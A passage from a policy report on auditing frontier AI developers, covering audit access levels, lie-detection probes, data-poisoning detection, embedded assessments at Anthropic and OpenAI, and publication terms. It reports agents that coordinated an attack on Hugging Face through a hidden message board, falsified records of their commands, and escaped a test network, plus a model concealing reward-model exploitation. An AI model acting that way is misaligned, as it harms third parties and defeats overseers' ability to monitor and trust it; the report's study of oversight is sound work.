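An auditor may do better to ask for more queries or computing power than for more access. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) compared the benefits of all three in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* For each of three audit tasks, they trained a probe, a small neural network that does the auditor's work. They varied how much of the audited model the probe could access, how many of the model's responses it had, and how many parameters the probe itself contained, which was their measure of computing power. The lowest level of access was the model's answer alone. Higher levels added a numerical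 score or word probabilities, and then the model's hidden layers, the successive stages of calculation between input and output.

**Fairness.** The first task was to estimate how differently a model treats two groups. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers, which are models that give a yes-or-no answer, and defined the fairness gap as

gap = | average prediction for group A − average prediction for group B |

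If a model approves 60% of one group and 45% of the other, the gap is 0.15. Each estimate used a probe of 4 to 100 queries. A larger probe reduced the average error by 0.02 to 0.10, and with reasonably large probes, more queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10. More access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03.

The gap in approval rates between the two groups can be measured from the model's answers, which the auditor already has. The problem is having too few of them. When approval rates are near 50%, comparing two people from each group gives a standard error of about 0.5, which is too large for the estimate to be useful. With 50 people from each group, the standard error falls to about 0.1.

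In the second task, the probe had to tell honest responses from manipulated ones. A dishonest developer sometimes answered the auditor's query with the model's response to a different input. For each query, the researchers chose a similar input that got the opposite answer with about the same confidence, so that the false response would look plausible.

Goyal and colleagues scored detection by AUROC, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen false response a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest one. A score of 0.5 is no better than random guessing, and 1 is perfect.

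A probe with access only to the model's predictions scored about 0.50, however many queries or parameters it had. Access to the numerical score behind each prediction added 0.08 on average. The hidden layer nearest the output added another 0.06, the middle layer almost nothing, and the layer nearest the input 0.05. That brings the average to about 0.69, which is well above chance but far from reliable. The layer nearest the input probably helps because it retains details of the model's actual input that later layers lose. More queries helped up to about 100 per model, mainly when the probe had access to more than the predictions.

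A dishonest developer could also try to invent the internal numbers. Goyal and colleagues expect that to be harder than changing one answer, because the numbers would have to be consistent across many layers, but they did not test it.

**Lies.** The third task used four openly available language models with 24 billion to 72 billion parameters. The researchers took existing transcripts in which each model had received an instruction either to answer truthfully or to deceive. They counted a reply as a lie if the model had been told to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question that it otherwise got right. The probe saw the question and the reply but not the instruction. The AUROC scores, averaged over the models, were:

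| Transcripts used to train the probe | No hidden layers | One hidden layer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | about 0.73 | 0.92 |
| 3,000 | 0.90 | 0.98 |

An auditor with access to one hidden layer and 100 transcripts therefore did slightly better than one with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers. Each further layer added 0.01 or less, and making the probe 25 times as large added at most 0.035 with 3,000 transcripts. These figures are averages, and the models differed widely. Using only the text of the replies, the probe scored 0.91 on Gemma and 0.78 on Mistral. Full access added 0.08 for Gemma and 0.21 for Mistral. A rule that gives auditors enough access to one model could therefore give them too little for another.

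Even a score of 0.98 leaves many false alarms when lies are rare. A detector with that score might catch 93% of lies and wrongly flag 7% of honest replies. If one reply in 1,000 is a lie, the detector would flag about 9 lies and 700 honest replies in every 10,000, and a person would have to sort through them.

Unfamiliar lies are a more serious problem. With the most data and full access, the probe scored 0.99 on the type of lie it was trained on, but only 0.67 on other types, such as a model falsely denying that it knew the answer to a dangerous question. On one of these types, it did no better than chance for two of the models. When the probe had access to hidden layers, more training transcripts generally made these scores slightly worse, possibly because it fit the original lies too closely.

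That drop matters for hidden failures because an auditor can train a detector only on examples of a failure that somebody has already found. The lie-detection results support giving auditors access to at least one hidden layer when they are looking for a known kind of deception, but they give little reason to expect the same detector to find a new kind. The fairness and manipulation results came from tiny classifiers, so they are better evidence about which resource matters for each task than about how well an audit of a frontier model would work.

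### Training data and other records

Outside-the-box access can help an auditor decide where to look. A list of internal tests shows what the developer has not tested, and training data can show what a model has learned to do. Researchers who examined widely used public datasets found hateful and sexual material, including child abuse, that others had overlooked.

In 2025, Marks and colleagues ran an auditing game to see whether teams could find an objective planted in a language model. The model had learned to exploit known biases in the reward model, the system that scores a model's answers during training, and not to reveal this. The auditing teams could use behavioural tests, interpretability tools and analysis of training data. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) reports that several teams found the objective but relied heavily on samples of the training data, and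 that the team without the data failed. That team also had no access to the model's weights, according to Goyal and colleagues, so its failure alone does not show which of the two it needed more.

Lamerton and Roger's experiment is more informative about training data, because their auditor did not need the weights. They had another AI model, Claude Haiku 4.5, read 100 randomly chosen training conversations from each dataset and rate how concerning they were. It identified examples of the planted loyalty without being told whom the trained model favoured, even when only about 3% of the training data was poisoned. Its ratings became less precise as the poisoned share fell.

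A sample of 100 conversations is enough when 3% are poisoned, because it will contain at least one poisoned conversation about 96% of the time. If only 0.1% were poisoned, it would contain one less than 10% of the time. Lamerton and Roger cite earlier research in which about 250 poisoned documents planted a backdoor during a model's main training, when it reads millions of documents or more. An auditor would have to scan nearly all of that data to have a good chance of finding them. The poisoned conversations in this experiment were also easy to recognise because they urged users towards extreme acts. Other researchers have passed traits from one model to another through data that looks harmless, and reading such data might reveal nothing.

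Charnock and colleagues argue that one kind of access cannot simply replace another. They say that backdoors are very hard to find with black-box access, even if the auditor has the full dataset. Lamerton and Roger's later result suggests that this claim about backdoors is too pessimistic when the poisoned examples are blatant, though it may well be right for subtler ones.

To find failures like the open internet connection in Anthropic's tests or the message board that OpenAI's agents built, an auditor needs operational records more than access to the model's internals. Neither the weights nor the training data would have revealed either failure. Operational records are also less affected by models recognising tests, because they can include what a model did during ordinary work.

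### Access levels for the EU code

The EU's code of practice requires developers to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access but does not spell out what that means. The code recognises three standards of practice, and Charnock and colleagues propose a level of access to match each:

| | Access Level 1 | Access Level 2 | Access Level 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard in the code | Best practice | State of the art | More innovative |
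| Access to the model | Black-box, including raw chain of thought, a version without refusal training, and filters that can be switched off | Adds log-probabilities, control over how the model picks words, and fine-tuning | Adds full access to activations and filters, and unrestricted fine-tuning methods |
| Information | System prompt, tools, topics covered in training, assertions about internal test results, details of safeguards | Adds detailed descriptions of how the developer ran its tests | Adds a breakdown of the training data, and full internal test reports and transcripts |
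| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| When it might suit | Minor updates and low-risk models | Large jumps in capability | Step changes in capability, or a release that depends on the result |

The match with the code is their own interpretation. They consider Level 2 clearly within reach for developers, and Level 3 still experimental.

Time can limit an audit as much as access does. The code treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but in 2025 UK AISI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. In a week, evaluators can run existing tests, but they can't easily design new ones, repeat failed runs or read a large set of documents.

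Charnock and colleagues designed these levels for evaluations of dangerous capabilities, which limits what they would reveal about the incidents of 2026. Only Level 3 includes transcripts of the developer's internal tests, which contained the evidence of Anthropic's break-ins. Even Level 3 does not clearly cover logs of what agents do in a company's everyday work.

### Developers' objections and secure access

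Developers have reasons to resist deeper access. An auditor could leak trade secrets, help someone steal a model's weights, or see private information about users. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, sort the security risks into seven categories after workshops and consultations with 39 experts, some of them from AI companies:

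- theft of the model
- reconstruction of its capabilities
- manipulation of the model
- bypassing of its safeguards
- accidental exposure
- compromised login credentials
- access that persists when it should have ended

The project takes developers' concerns seriously, as might be expected given Google's support, but it aimed to make outside evaluation easier. The last three risks are mostly ordinary account management problems and would arise even in an audit with modest access.

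The risk to trade secrets and weights grows with access. Log-probabilities can reveal details of a model's size and design. Activations and gradients (which show how a change in one number would affect the result) could help someone reconstruct parts of the model, possibly including weights. A company might also worry that an auditor who works for several developers will carry knowledge from one to another.

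Some of these risks exist without auditors. Goyal and colleagues note that people can already use ordinary paid access to infer a model's characteristics, extract some of its training data, or train a cheaper model to imitate it. Casper and colleagues say that employees may be a greater risk than auditors, because AI companies regularly recruit from one another. While lobbying on the EU's AI Act in 2021, Google claimed that there would always be better ways to check an AI system than access to its source code. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated.

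An auditor can use many white-box methods without holding a copy of the weights. Casper and colleagues call this "de facto" white-box access. The auditor sends a program to the developer's servers, where it runs on the model, and receives only the results. In one version, the auditor first develops the program on a mock model with mock data. This arrangement could also answer part of the privacy objection, since a program could search users' conversations for signs of a failure and let the auditor read only the few it flagged.

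It is hard to decide which results are safe to return. A small subset of a model's weights may be harmless, while certain calculations based on the weights could let someone reconstruct them. Casper and colleagues therefore want a process in which a developer can object to a specific request and someone else settles the dispute. Some cryptographic tools let an auditor check a model or dataset without seeing it, but Charnock and colleagues think these tools must become more efficient before anyone can rely on them at scale.

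Auditors could also work in a secure room at the developer's offices, which gives them more freedom than a remote connection and is a step towards embedded assessment. The International Atomic Energy Agency has more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries who examine nuclear facilities on site. Financial auditors handle confidential records under contracts and professional rules with penalties for leaks. For AI audits, Charnock and colleagues suggest similar contracts, along with accounts that expire automatically, access limited to what each person needs, and a log of everything the auditor opens. These measures take up staff time, and a developer may have few people who know how to run them.

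The security objection applies more strongly to sharing a model's weights than to sharing the records that would have exposed the incidents of 2026. A transcript of an agent breaking out of a test network does not contain the weights. It may contain stolen passwords, personal information or details of an attack, as Anthropic's did, but the developer can remove these or show them to the auditor on site.

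## Assessors inside the company and control over what they publish

An embedded assessor is an outsider who works inside the developer, usually at its offices, with access like an employee's to systems, documents and staff. They can look for failures in how the company runs its models as well as in the models themselves. The company risks exposing more secrets than it would with a remote tester, so it has more reason to control what the assessor publishes. METR carried out the first two embedded assessments of frontier developers in 2026, the second with Redwood Research. Since September, developers and evaluators have been arguing over the terms for later assessments.

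### What someone on the inside can examine

A remote tester can discover that an agent would scan a network without permission, but not whether the company's monitor would detect the scan, who would get the alarm, or whether that person would act on it. In June 2026, OpenAI's on-call staff let a test continue after such an alarm, and nobody could have predicted that by testing a model.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommends that assessors examine at least three parts of a company's internal use of AI: monitoring, permissions and alignment. They would check whether monitors cover the activity that matters and reliably flag harmful behaviour, and whether staff review the flags properly. They would also check what restrictions the company places on its agents and whether the agents can get around them. Finally, they would test models for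 behaviour such as deception throughout development, and judge whether the company's alignment methods are likely to keep working on more capable models.

Assessors inside the company need access to live systems, such as monitors, test environments and unreleased models, and to records such as agents' logs and incident reports. They also need to talk to staff. For example, a log that a remote tester would never see might show that somebody closed an alarm after two minutes. An assessor in the building can ask that person why, and may learn that the same alarm goes off 50 times a day.

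Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a model's final version shortly before release is too late for some of the worst risks. By then, a misaligned model may have spent months at work inside the company, where it could try to corrupt its successor. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it wants to do embedded work itself. However, the Hugging Face break-in supports the argument, because it happened during an internal test.

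### Three weeks at Anthropic and six days at OpenAI

The first embedded assessment took place at Anthropic in March 2026. One METR researcher spent three weeks testing part of the system that monitors the company's internal agents and found several weaknesses the company had not known about. This is good evidence that an outsider can find weaknesses a developer has missed. Because one person tested only part of the system, the assessment gives little indication of how much the monitoring misses overall.

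The second assessment was an investigation of a known incident. In late July, two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research went to OpenAI to study the agents that had attacked Hugging Face. They had seven questions to answer, including what the agents did and in what order, how they worked together, why they joined the attack, and how they tampered with the records of their actions.

OpenAI gave the assessors about 1,300 transcripts, each with the actions and raw reasoning of a single agent, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the message board the agents had built. METR found that roughly 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face.

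The researchers originally had two days on site. OpenAI invited them back twice in August, which brought the total to six days. On the second visit, they ran more experiments and asked how OpenAI had put the data together. They noted in their draft report after that visit that the data was incomplete, and on the third visit OpenAI gave them a fuller set of transcripts.

A report written after two days could easily have missed the main organiser. The assessors first took "PHASEONE", a word that kept appearing in the agents' messages, for a stage of a joint project. On the third visit they learned that it was an agent's name, and usually meant one agent that had been directing hundreds of others.

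Charnock and colleagues note that the researchers could not query the main model involved or look directly at data from OpenAI's infrastructure. They therefore could not rerun the agents under altered conditions, something Anthropic later did with its own break-ins.

The transcripts were also far too long for three people to read, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents that METR describes as often unreliable. A small part of the agents' activity was missing even from the final data.

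In about 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated, agents had falsified part of the record so that it showed a different command from the one that had run. All the falsification that METR saw was on a small scale, but it means that even an assessor with every transcript can be misled about what happened. Direct access to infrastructure data would have helped METR check the transcripts against records that the agents could not alter.

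### Who chooses and pays the assessor

Both assessments happened because the developer agreed to them. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's, Sam Altman, promised to make embedded assessments a regular practice, and Altman spoke of "employee-like access". The promises left each company free to choose its own assessors.

Anthropic's first choice was Faculty, the AI arm of the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic pays for the work, but *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company said pooled or government funding would be better. An evaluator paid directly by a developer may lose the contract if it embarrasses that developer. If several developers paid into a common fund and somebody else chose the evaluators, no single developer could punish an unwelcome report in this way.

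METR took no payment from OpenAI for its investigation, but it accepted roughly $400,000 in free credits to use OpenAI's models in its experiments. METR estimates that it used all the credits on the investigation, so they were closer to a research expense than a fee.

Even an unpaid assessor depends on developers to invite it back. METR acknowledges in a footnote that it was aware its report might discourage developers from bringing in outsiders after future incidents, and that this concern "impacted judgment calls we made while navigating the drafting, editing and redaction process". METR stands by its substantive claims and conclusions, but readers cannot tell which passages would have been blunter without this concern. Other assessors who depend on invitations presumably feel the same pressure, whether or not they mention it.

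On 16 November OpenAI announced four assessors: METR, Transluce, Apollo Research and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes the arrangement as a pilot. Under the terms in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce accepts no payment, but OpenAI covers computing costs and provides equipment and a workspace. OpenAI must also approve each member of the team, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. These are ordinary grounds for vetting someone who will handle secrets, although a company could interpret them broadly to keep out a critic.

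Goodfire's findings, unlike those of the other three assessments, are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to improve safety. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, writes that this arrangement looks much like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. This work may well make models safer, but it gives the public less of an independent check than the other three do.

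### Who decides what the assessor sees

Limits on access shape an assessor's findings before anyone edits a draft, because an assessor can report only on what it was able to examine. The four pilots differ considerably in the access they give. METR is to examine misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed. It sets its own priorities within that run. It can also query versions of the model saved at different points in training, which it could not do in the summer. Transluce has six weeks from early December to judge whether OpenAI's internal tests catch behaviour such as deception and manipulation.

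Apollo's pilot is the most ambitious. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its staff will work inside OpenAI for four months and look for signs that models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors. The plan is to test four claims:

- Training did not reward subversion.
- Strong tests do not bring subversion out.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
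- If a model reasoned about subversion, OpenAI could detect that reasoning.

This follows the design in Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), in which the assessor tries to verify or disprove a developer's specific safety claims and reports the result publicly. A claim gives the assessor something specific to check and makes it harder for either side to be vague afterwards. But the assessor can miss a failure that nobody thought to make a claim about. The message board at OpenAI would probably have been such a failure, because the leaders responsible for incident response did not know it existed.

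By early December the scope of Apollo's pilot was in dispute. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI had interpreted the full scope as "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. Apollo could hardly judge what models do during internal use from one part of a training run. *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 2026) adds that researchers from Nightingale, the group behind the report on the German wiki, think the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching any definite finding.

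Critics had already objected to the limits on conversations with staff. Under Apollo's terms, OpenAI approves a list of employees the assessors can talk to. If anyone else approaches them, the assessors must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Nightingale's founder, Sydney Von Arx, points out that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. She says employees "help you find your blind spots".

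These rules matter most for an employee who wants to raise a concern quietly. Someone who had watched colleagues dismiss a warning could not tell Apollo about it without OpenAI finding out, unless they were already on the list. California's SB 53 would not obviously help either, because its whistleblower protection does not mention reports to outside assessors.

OpenAI says that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time. It also told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list. Tomek Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for the summer investigation and one of three safety employees the company later fired. He called Altman's September promise "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to walk back quietly.

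The critics are right that at least Transluce's pilot does not match that promise. Transluce writes that its access "is not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI decides whether to grant any request for more. Transluce may publish a list of what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions, which gives OpenAI some reason not to refuse without good cause. Even so, the pilots give much more access than most outside evaluators have had. Transluce's staff can read a model's raw chain of thought, many transcripts from earlier training and test runs, and the documents in which OpenAI argues that its models are safe.

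### The argument over publication

The company usually sees a draft of an assessor's findings before the public does. In September, Amodei said outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". Days later, OpenAI said assessors should have "editorial independence".

In October, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported, citing two unnamed people familiar with the talks, that both companies had privately sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) adds that both wanted strict control until at least 5 October, several weeks after their public promises. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed.

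The companies' main concern is that someone who spends months inside a developer could take trade secrets to a rival. Ideas under discussion included having company employees watch the assessors at work and barring assessors from working inside two developers at the same time. Both measures address leaks by individuals, and neither requires the company to control an assessor's report.

A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that what developers regard as crucial intellectual property can overlap with what readers of a published report need to judge a model's risk. For example, the way a company rewards a model during training may explain why the model cheats, but competitors would also like to copy it. A company and an assessor could therefore disagree in good faith about whether to publish it.

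Both companies disputed parts of the account. Anthropic said that evaluators it has worked with before choose their own methods and decide what to publish, but that it keeps a right to review and approve reports by new firms while they learn how its models work. This largely confirms the account for new firms. The right to approve a report in effect lets Anthropic hold it back, which is hard to reconcile with publication "without editorial control". If Faculty, Anthropic's first embedded evaluator, counts as a new firm, it needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

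OpenAI said it did not want to approve whole reports. It usually removes confidential details, and evaluators can say when it has made large cuts. That is closer to what it promised in September, but a great deal depends on what counts as confidential. Its agreements with three sets of assessors give different answers:

| | METR and Redwood Research, July to August | Apollo Research, announced in November | Transluce, from December |
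| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What OpenAI may cut or ask to cut | Any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work | Confidential information, including evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Other limits on publication | None stated | Nothing based on conversations with staff, unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently | No results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
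| What the assessor may say about the limits | Whether OpenAI cut anything important that the report does not mention | How the cuts affect its conclusions and readers' ability to judge them | Whether the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions |

Apollo's terms improve on METR's in one respect, because they rule out cuts made only to avoid embarrassment. The condition on staff conversations works against this improvement. If an engineer tells Apollo that nobody reads the alerts from a certain monitor, Apollo can publish this if it finds logs that prove it or if OpenAI confirms it. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions, but it cannot publish what the engineer said. The rule protects OpenAI from a report based on gossip, but it also gives the company a say over the evidence that an embedded assessor is best placed to collect.

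Transluce's terms ban it from publishing results about internal-only models, which could hide more. One of the models in the Hugging Face attack was an internal prototype, and METR's report discusses it at length. Under Transluce's terms, METR would have had to omit those findings. OpenAI will give Transluce access to at least one internal-only model, so Transluce may learn of a serious failure that it cannot make public.

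### What redaction did to METR's report

The published report on the Hugging Face attack shows in outline what OpenAI removed. METR's private version quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI limited the public version to thirty for intellectual property reasons, and METR replaced some of the others with marked paraphrases. OpenAI also removed part of one agent's name and some figures, such as details of the transcripts' length.

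METR and OpenAI tried to agree on wording to describe each cut. As a further safeguard for anything they could not agree on, METR included a statement at the front of the report about whether important information was missing. METR wrote there that, apart from cuts noted in the text, "OpenAI redacted no additional information that was important to our conclusions".

Such a statement allows a reader who trusts METR to trust the redacted report nearly as much as the full one. If METR had said otherwise, the reader would have learned only that something important was missing. The statement also covers only cuts. OpenAI commented on the draft's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone too, and METR made changes in response. Such comments can improve a report or soften it, and a reader of the final text cannot tell which happened.

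OpenAI published its own account of the incident, which drew partly on METR's work. METR did not see that account before publication and was not asked to confirm it, so the investigation is not an endorsement of the account.

A company can also ask for time to fix findings before they are published. OpenAI's principles for outside assessors, published in September, include such a period, as Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. This is normal practice for security flaws, since a report that describes a weakness in a monitor tells others how to get past it. The period needs a firm end date, because otherwise a company could delay the report by putting off the repair.

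### Where an unresolved concern goes

An assessor may find something serious but fail to persuade the staff who deal with it, as might well have happened at OpenAI before the July break-in. The assessor then needs a way to take the finding to someone else.

Under its agreement, Transluce takes a disagreement about access, redactions or other conditions first to its contact at OpenAI, then to the company's executives and the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. If that isn't enough, Transluce can approach the committee directly. The committee also receives the complete, unredacted findings, including, it appears, those on internal-only models.

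This is probably the strongest part of the agreement, because executives cannot keep an unwelcome result from the body that oversees them. But the committee is part of the organisation being assessed, and Transluce's published terms include no provision for reporting concerns to a government authority. If the committee decided to do nothing about a dangerous internal model, the public would not find out from Transluce's report.

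Charnock and colleagues propose adding steps at the start and end of the escalation chain. Each developer would name a senior employee responsible for safety and make that person formally accountable for the response to the assessors' findings. Serious or unresolved concerns would go to the board or a similar body, which at Anthropic could be its Long-Term Benefit Trust. As embedded assessments mature, the most serious concerns would go to a government body if all other steps had failed.

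### Conditions for a lasting arrangement

Evaluators began to set their own conditions soon after the chief executives made their promises. On 18 September the AI Evaluator Forum, a coalition that includes METR, published a letter with dozens of signatories, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026) reports that the signatories ask for the same access to systems, data, tools and workspaces that a company's own assessors have, along with access to the board, freedom to publish and protection from retaliation.

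The signatories want each developer to admit several evaluators with different specialities. This would help detect failures, because a specialist in training methods may not notice a badly configured network. It should also make each evaluator a little less afraid of losing access, provided the company cannot keep only the friendliest one.

Charnock and colleagues go into more detail. They divide the design of an embedded assessment into seven questions and recommend an answer to each:

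| Question | Main options | Recommendation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What do assessors examine? | Monitoring, agents' permissions, alignment | All three at a minimum, and more areas later |
| How do they gather information? | Systems, staff, documents | All three, with the same access as employees who do similar work |
| How long do they stay? | A fixed period, a flexible period, continuously | Continuously |
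| When do they come? | When the developer chooses, at regular intervals, after certain events, unannounced | Continuous presence, with targeted investigations after serious incidents or major changes |
| What terms apply? | Access, security, independence, legal protection | Terms on all four, agreed in advance |
| What do they publish? | Nothing, a notice that the review took place, a summary, a detailed report | A detailed report at least every quarter |
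| Where do concerns go? | Nowhere formal, a senior employee, the board, a government body | A senior employee, then the board, and eventually government |

They would reverse the usual burden of justifying access. The developer would have to give the assessor whatever it asked for or state a specific reason for refusing. Under Transluce's agreement, access is at OpenAI's discretion.

The developer would see each report in advance and could remove only narrowly defined sensitive information. It could not remove a finding because it was unfavourable. The assessor would keep editorial control and would state whether any cut was material to its conclusions. Under METR's terms in the summer, by contrast, OpenAI could remove nearly anything that was not already public.

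The case for continuous assessment is that these systems change quickly. A monitor that worked in March may not cover the tools agents are using in June, and an assessor who visits once a year will see neither the change nor whether an earlier repair lasted. Quarterly reports would also make it harder for companies to stay silent. Anthropic's January break-in went unnoticed long enough to span at least two such reports, though assessors would have found it only if they had looked at the right batch of transcripts.

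A permanent presence takes more staff time and exposes more of the company's secrets. Charnock and colleagues suggest that companies keep assessors physically separate from unrelated work, limit what they may take off site, and make them wait before joining a competitor. Standard contracts and a dedicated contact at each company would save some of the time now spent on negotiations. Charnock and colleagues also accept that a company may worry about what else an assessor will come across, including misconduct that could damage its reputation or lead to legal action. They propose settling in advance what happens if a court or an authority demands the assessor's material.

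Finally, the developer would have to respond to each report by publishing which recommendations it intended to adopt and how, followed by regular updates on its progress. The assessors' next report would list the recommendations it had still not addressed. No developer has yet agreed to the full set of terms. Of the two completed assessments, one lasted three weeks and the other six days, so nobody knows how independent an outside assessor would remain after a year inside the company.

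## How disclosure and audits strengthen or weaken each other

A developer's own disclosures are a natural starting point for an external auditor because they contain claims to test and incidents to follow up. The audit then shows whether those disclosures were true and complete. Disclosure and audits can also undermine each other, because a company has a reason to look less hard for problems if it must report whatever it finds, and to show its auditor less if the auditor must publish everything.

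### What disclosures give an auditor

In their paper on models used inside companies, Charnock and colleagues point out that a disclosure creates a record that outsiders can check later claims and practices against. Specific disclosures are more useful for this than vague ones. If a developer writes that human experts review 90% of the changes to its training process, an auditor can pick 200 changes at random and count how many were reviewed. The auditor can't do this if the developer writes only that it has "appropriate human oversight".

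Disclosures also help an auditor decide which systems to examine. An unannounced model that does important work inside a company may contribute more to the company's risk than any public product, but an auditor who doesn't know about the model will examine other systems instead.

According to the Frontier Model Forum, assessors who repeat a developer's tests usually concentrate on results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold. An example is a result that puts a model just below the developer's limit for autonomous AI research. Repeating a test can expose a mistake in the original or show that the result depends on small details of the prompt. Assessors can also review a test without running it. They may conclude that a quiz about pathogens measures general knowledge of microbiology, not the ability to make a weapon. To repeat a test properly, they may need the exact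 prompts and scoring rules, which system cards seldom include.

An incident report gives the auditor an example of a failure that got past the safeguards. An auditor who already works at the company can start investigating it the same day, without the repeated visits that METR needed at OpenAI.

### What an audit can check

A disclosure may be false, or it may be true and leave out what matters. How much of this an auditor can catch depends on the effort and access involved. Brundage and colleagues define four "AI Assurance Levels", with very uncertain estimates of cost:

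| Level | How the auditor works | What the audit can reveal | What it would probably miss | Estimated cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | A few weeks, relying heavily on the company's statements | Glaring gaps between policies and documents | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2 | Months, relying mainly on direct evidence | Carelessness; selective use of favourable test results | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample; secret training runs | $1 million or more |
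| 3 | Years, with access to all the company's activities | Most concealment; large secret training runs | Deception that compromises the auditor's own monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
| 4 | Continuous checks of hardware and tamper-evident logs, with surprise inspections | Deliberate deception, including small secret training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

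In January 2026, they considered level 3 very difficult and level 4 infeasible. They counted METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report among the first audits at level 1.

For failures like the ones of 2026, the step from level 1 to level 2 probably matters most. A level 1 auditor might read that a test network has no internet connection and confirm that the company has a policy requiring this. A level 2 auditor could try to connect, and would have found the fault in Anthropic's tests if the sample had included that network.

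Brundage and colleagues suggest checking that a disclosure is complete by randomly sampling logs and comparing public documents with private ones. If a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should count the refusal as evidence against the company (an adverse inference). Without this rule, refusing access would be a fairly safe way to hide a failure.

People may prepare better disclosures if they expect an audit. Charnock and colleagues cite research in which employees tended to do better work when they expected one.

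### How outsiders can judge the auditor

Readers of an audit need a way to tell a thorough auditor from a lenient one. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state in every report what they examined, what they left out and why, how much confidence their conclusions deserve, and the reasoning behind them. Auditors should also document their methods well enough for others to repeat them.

At the end of 2025, practice fell far short of this. Some system cards mentioned outside evaluators without naming them, so readers could not check an evaluator's record or ask how it had done the work. A company that chooses its evaluators in private can also keep looking until it finds a lenient one.

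Incident reports are a tougher check on auditors. Suppose an auditor concludes in March that a test network is sealed, and in May the company reports that an agent escaped through it. Either the auditor missed the fault or the network has changed since the audit, and people relying on the audit should know either way. They can find out only if they have both documents. California keeps incident reports confidential, so the public there could not compare the two.

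### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented. Its purpose is to show how reports and audits combine.

Suppose a developer's systems fail 100 times in a year and the developer detects 60 of the failures. The law covers 30 of those, and the developer reports 80% of them, so people outside the company learn of 24 failures.

That leaves 76. The developer knows about 36 of them: 30 that the law does not cover and 6 that it should have reported. It has not noticed the other 40.

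If an auditor works without the developer's records and finds 30% of all failures, whether or not the developer has detected them, the audit finds 30 failures. On average, the developer has already reported 7.2 of these, so the audit adds 22.8 and brings the total to 46.8.

An auditor who reads the developer's internal incident log finds more failures. If this auditor finds 80% of the 36 failures that the developer detected but did not report (28.8) and 30% of the 40 that it did not detect (12), the total rises to 64.8.

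The auditor may also share the developer's blind spots, perhaps because both use the same monitors or have the same ideas about what could go wrong. In that case the log still yields 28.8 failures, but the auditor finds none of the 40, so the total is 52.8.

| | Reported by the developer | Added from failures the developer knew about | Added from failures it had not noticed | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
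| Disclosure alone | 24 | 0 | 0 | 24 |
| Auditor without the log | 24 | 10.8 | 12 | 46.8 |
| Auditor with the log | 24 | 28.8 | 12 | 64.8 |
| Auditor with the log and the same blind spots | 24 | 28.8 | 0 | 52.8 |

The auditor with blind spots finds more failures in total than the auditor without the log. But the totals treat all failures as equally important, and nobody is repairing the 12 that only the auditor without the log would find. A developer could reasonably prefer that auditor despite the lower total.

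A broader law would also help. If it covered every failure the developer detected, and the developer still reported 80%, outsiders would learn of 48 failures without any audit, slightly more than the narrow law and the auditor without the log reveal together. But a reporting law alone could never reveal more than the 60 failures the developer knows about.

The totals include every failure that anyone outside the company learns of, even if only an auditor bound to secrecy does. The public might learn of far fewer of these failures.

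### When reporting pays

The example assumes that the developer reports 80% of the failures it should. Whether a real company reports depends partly on what silence would cost. The standard economic account comes from Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*. In their model, someone who has broken a rule reports it only if

r ≤ p × s

where r is the penalty for those who report, p is the chance that the authority would otherwise find out, and s is the penalty if it does.

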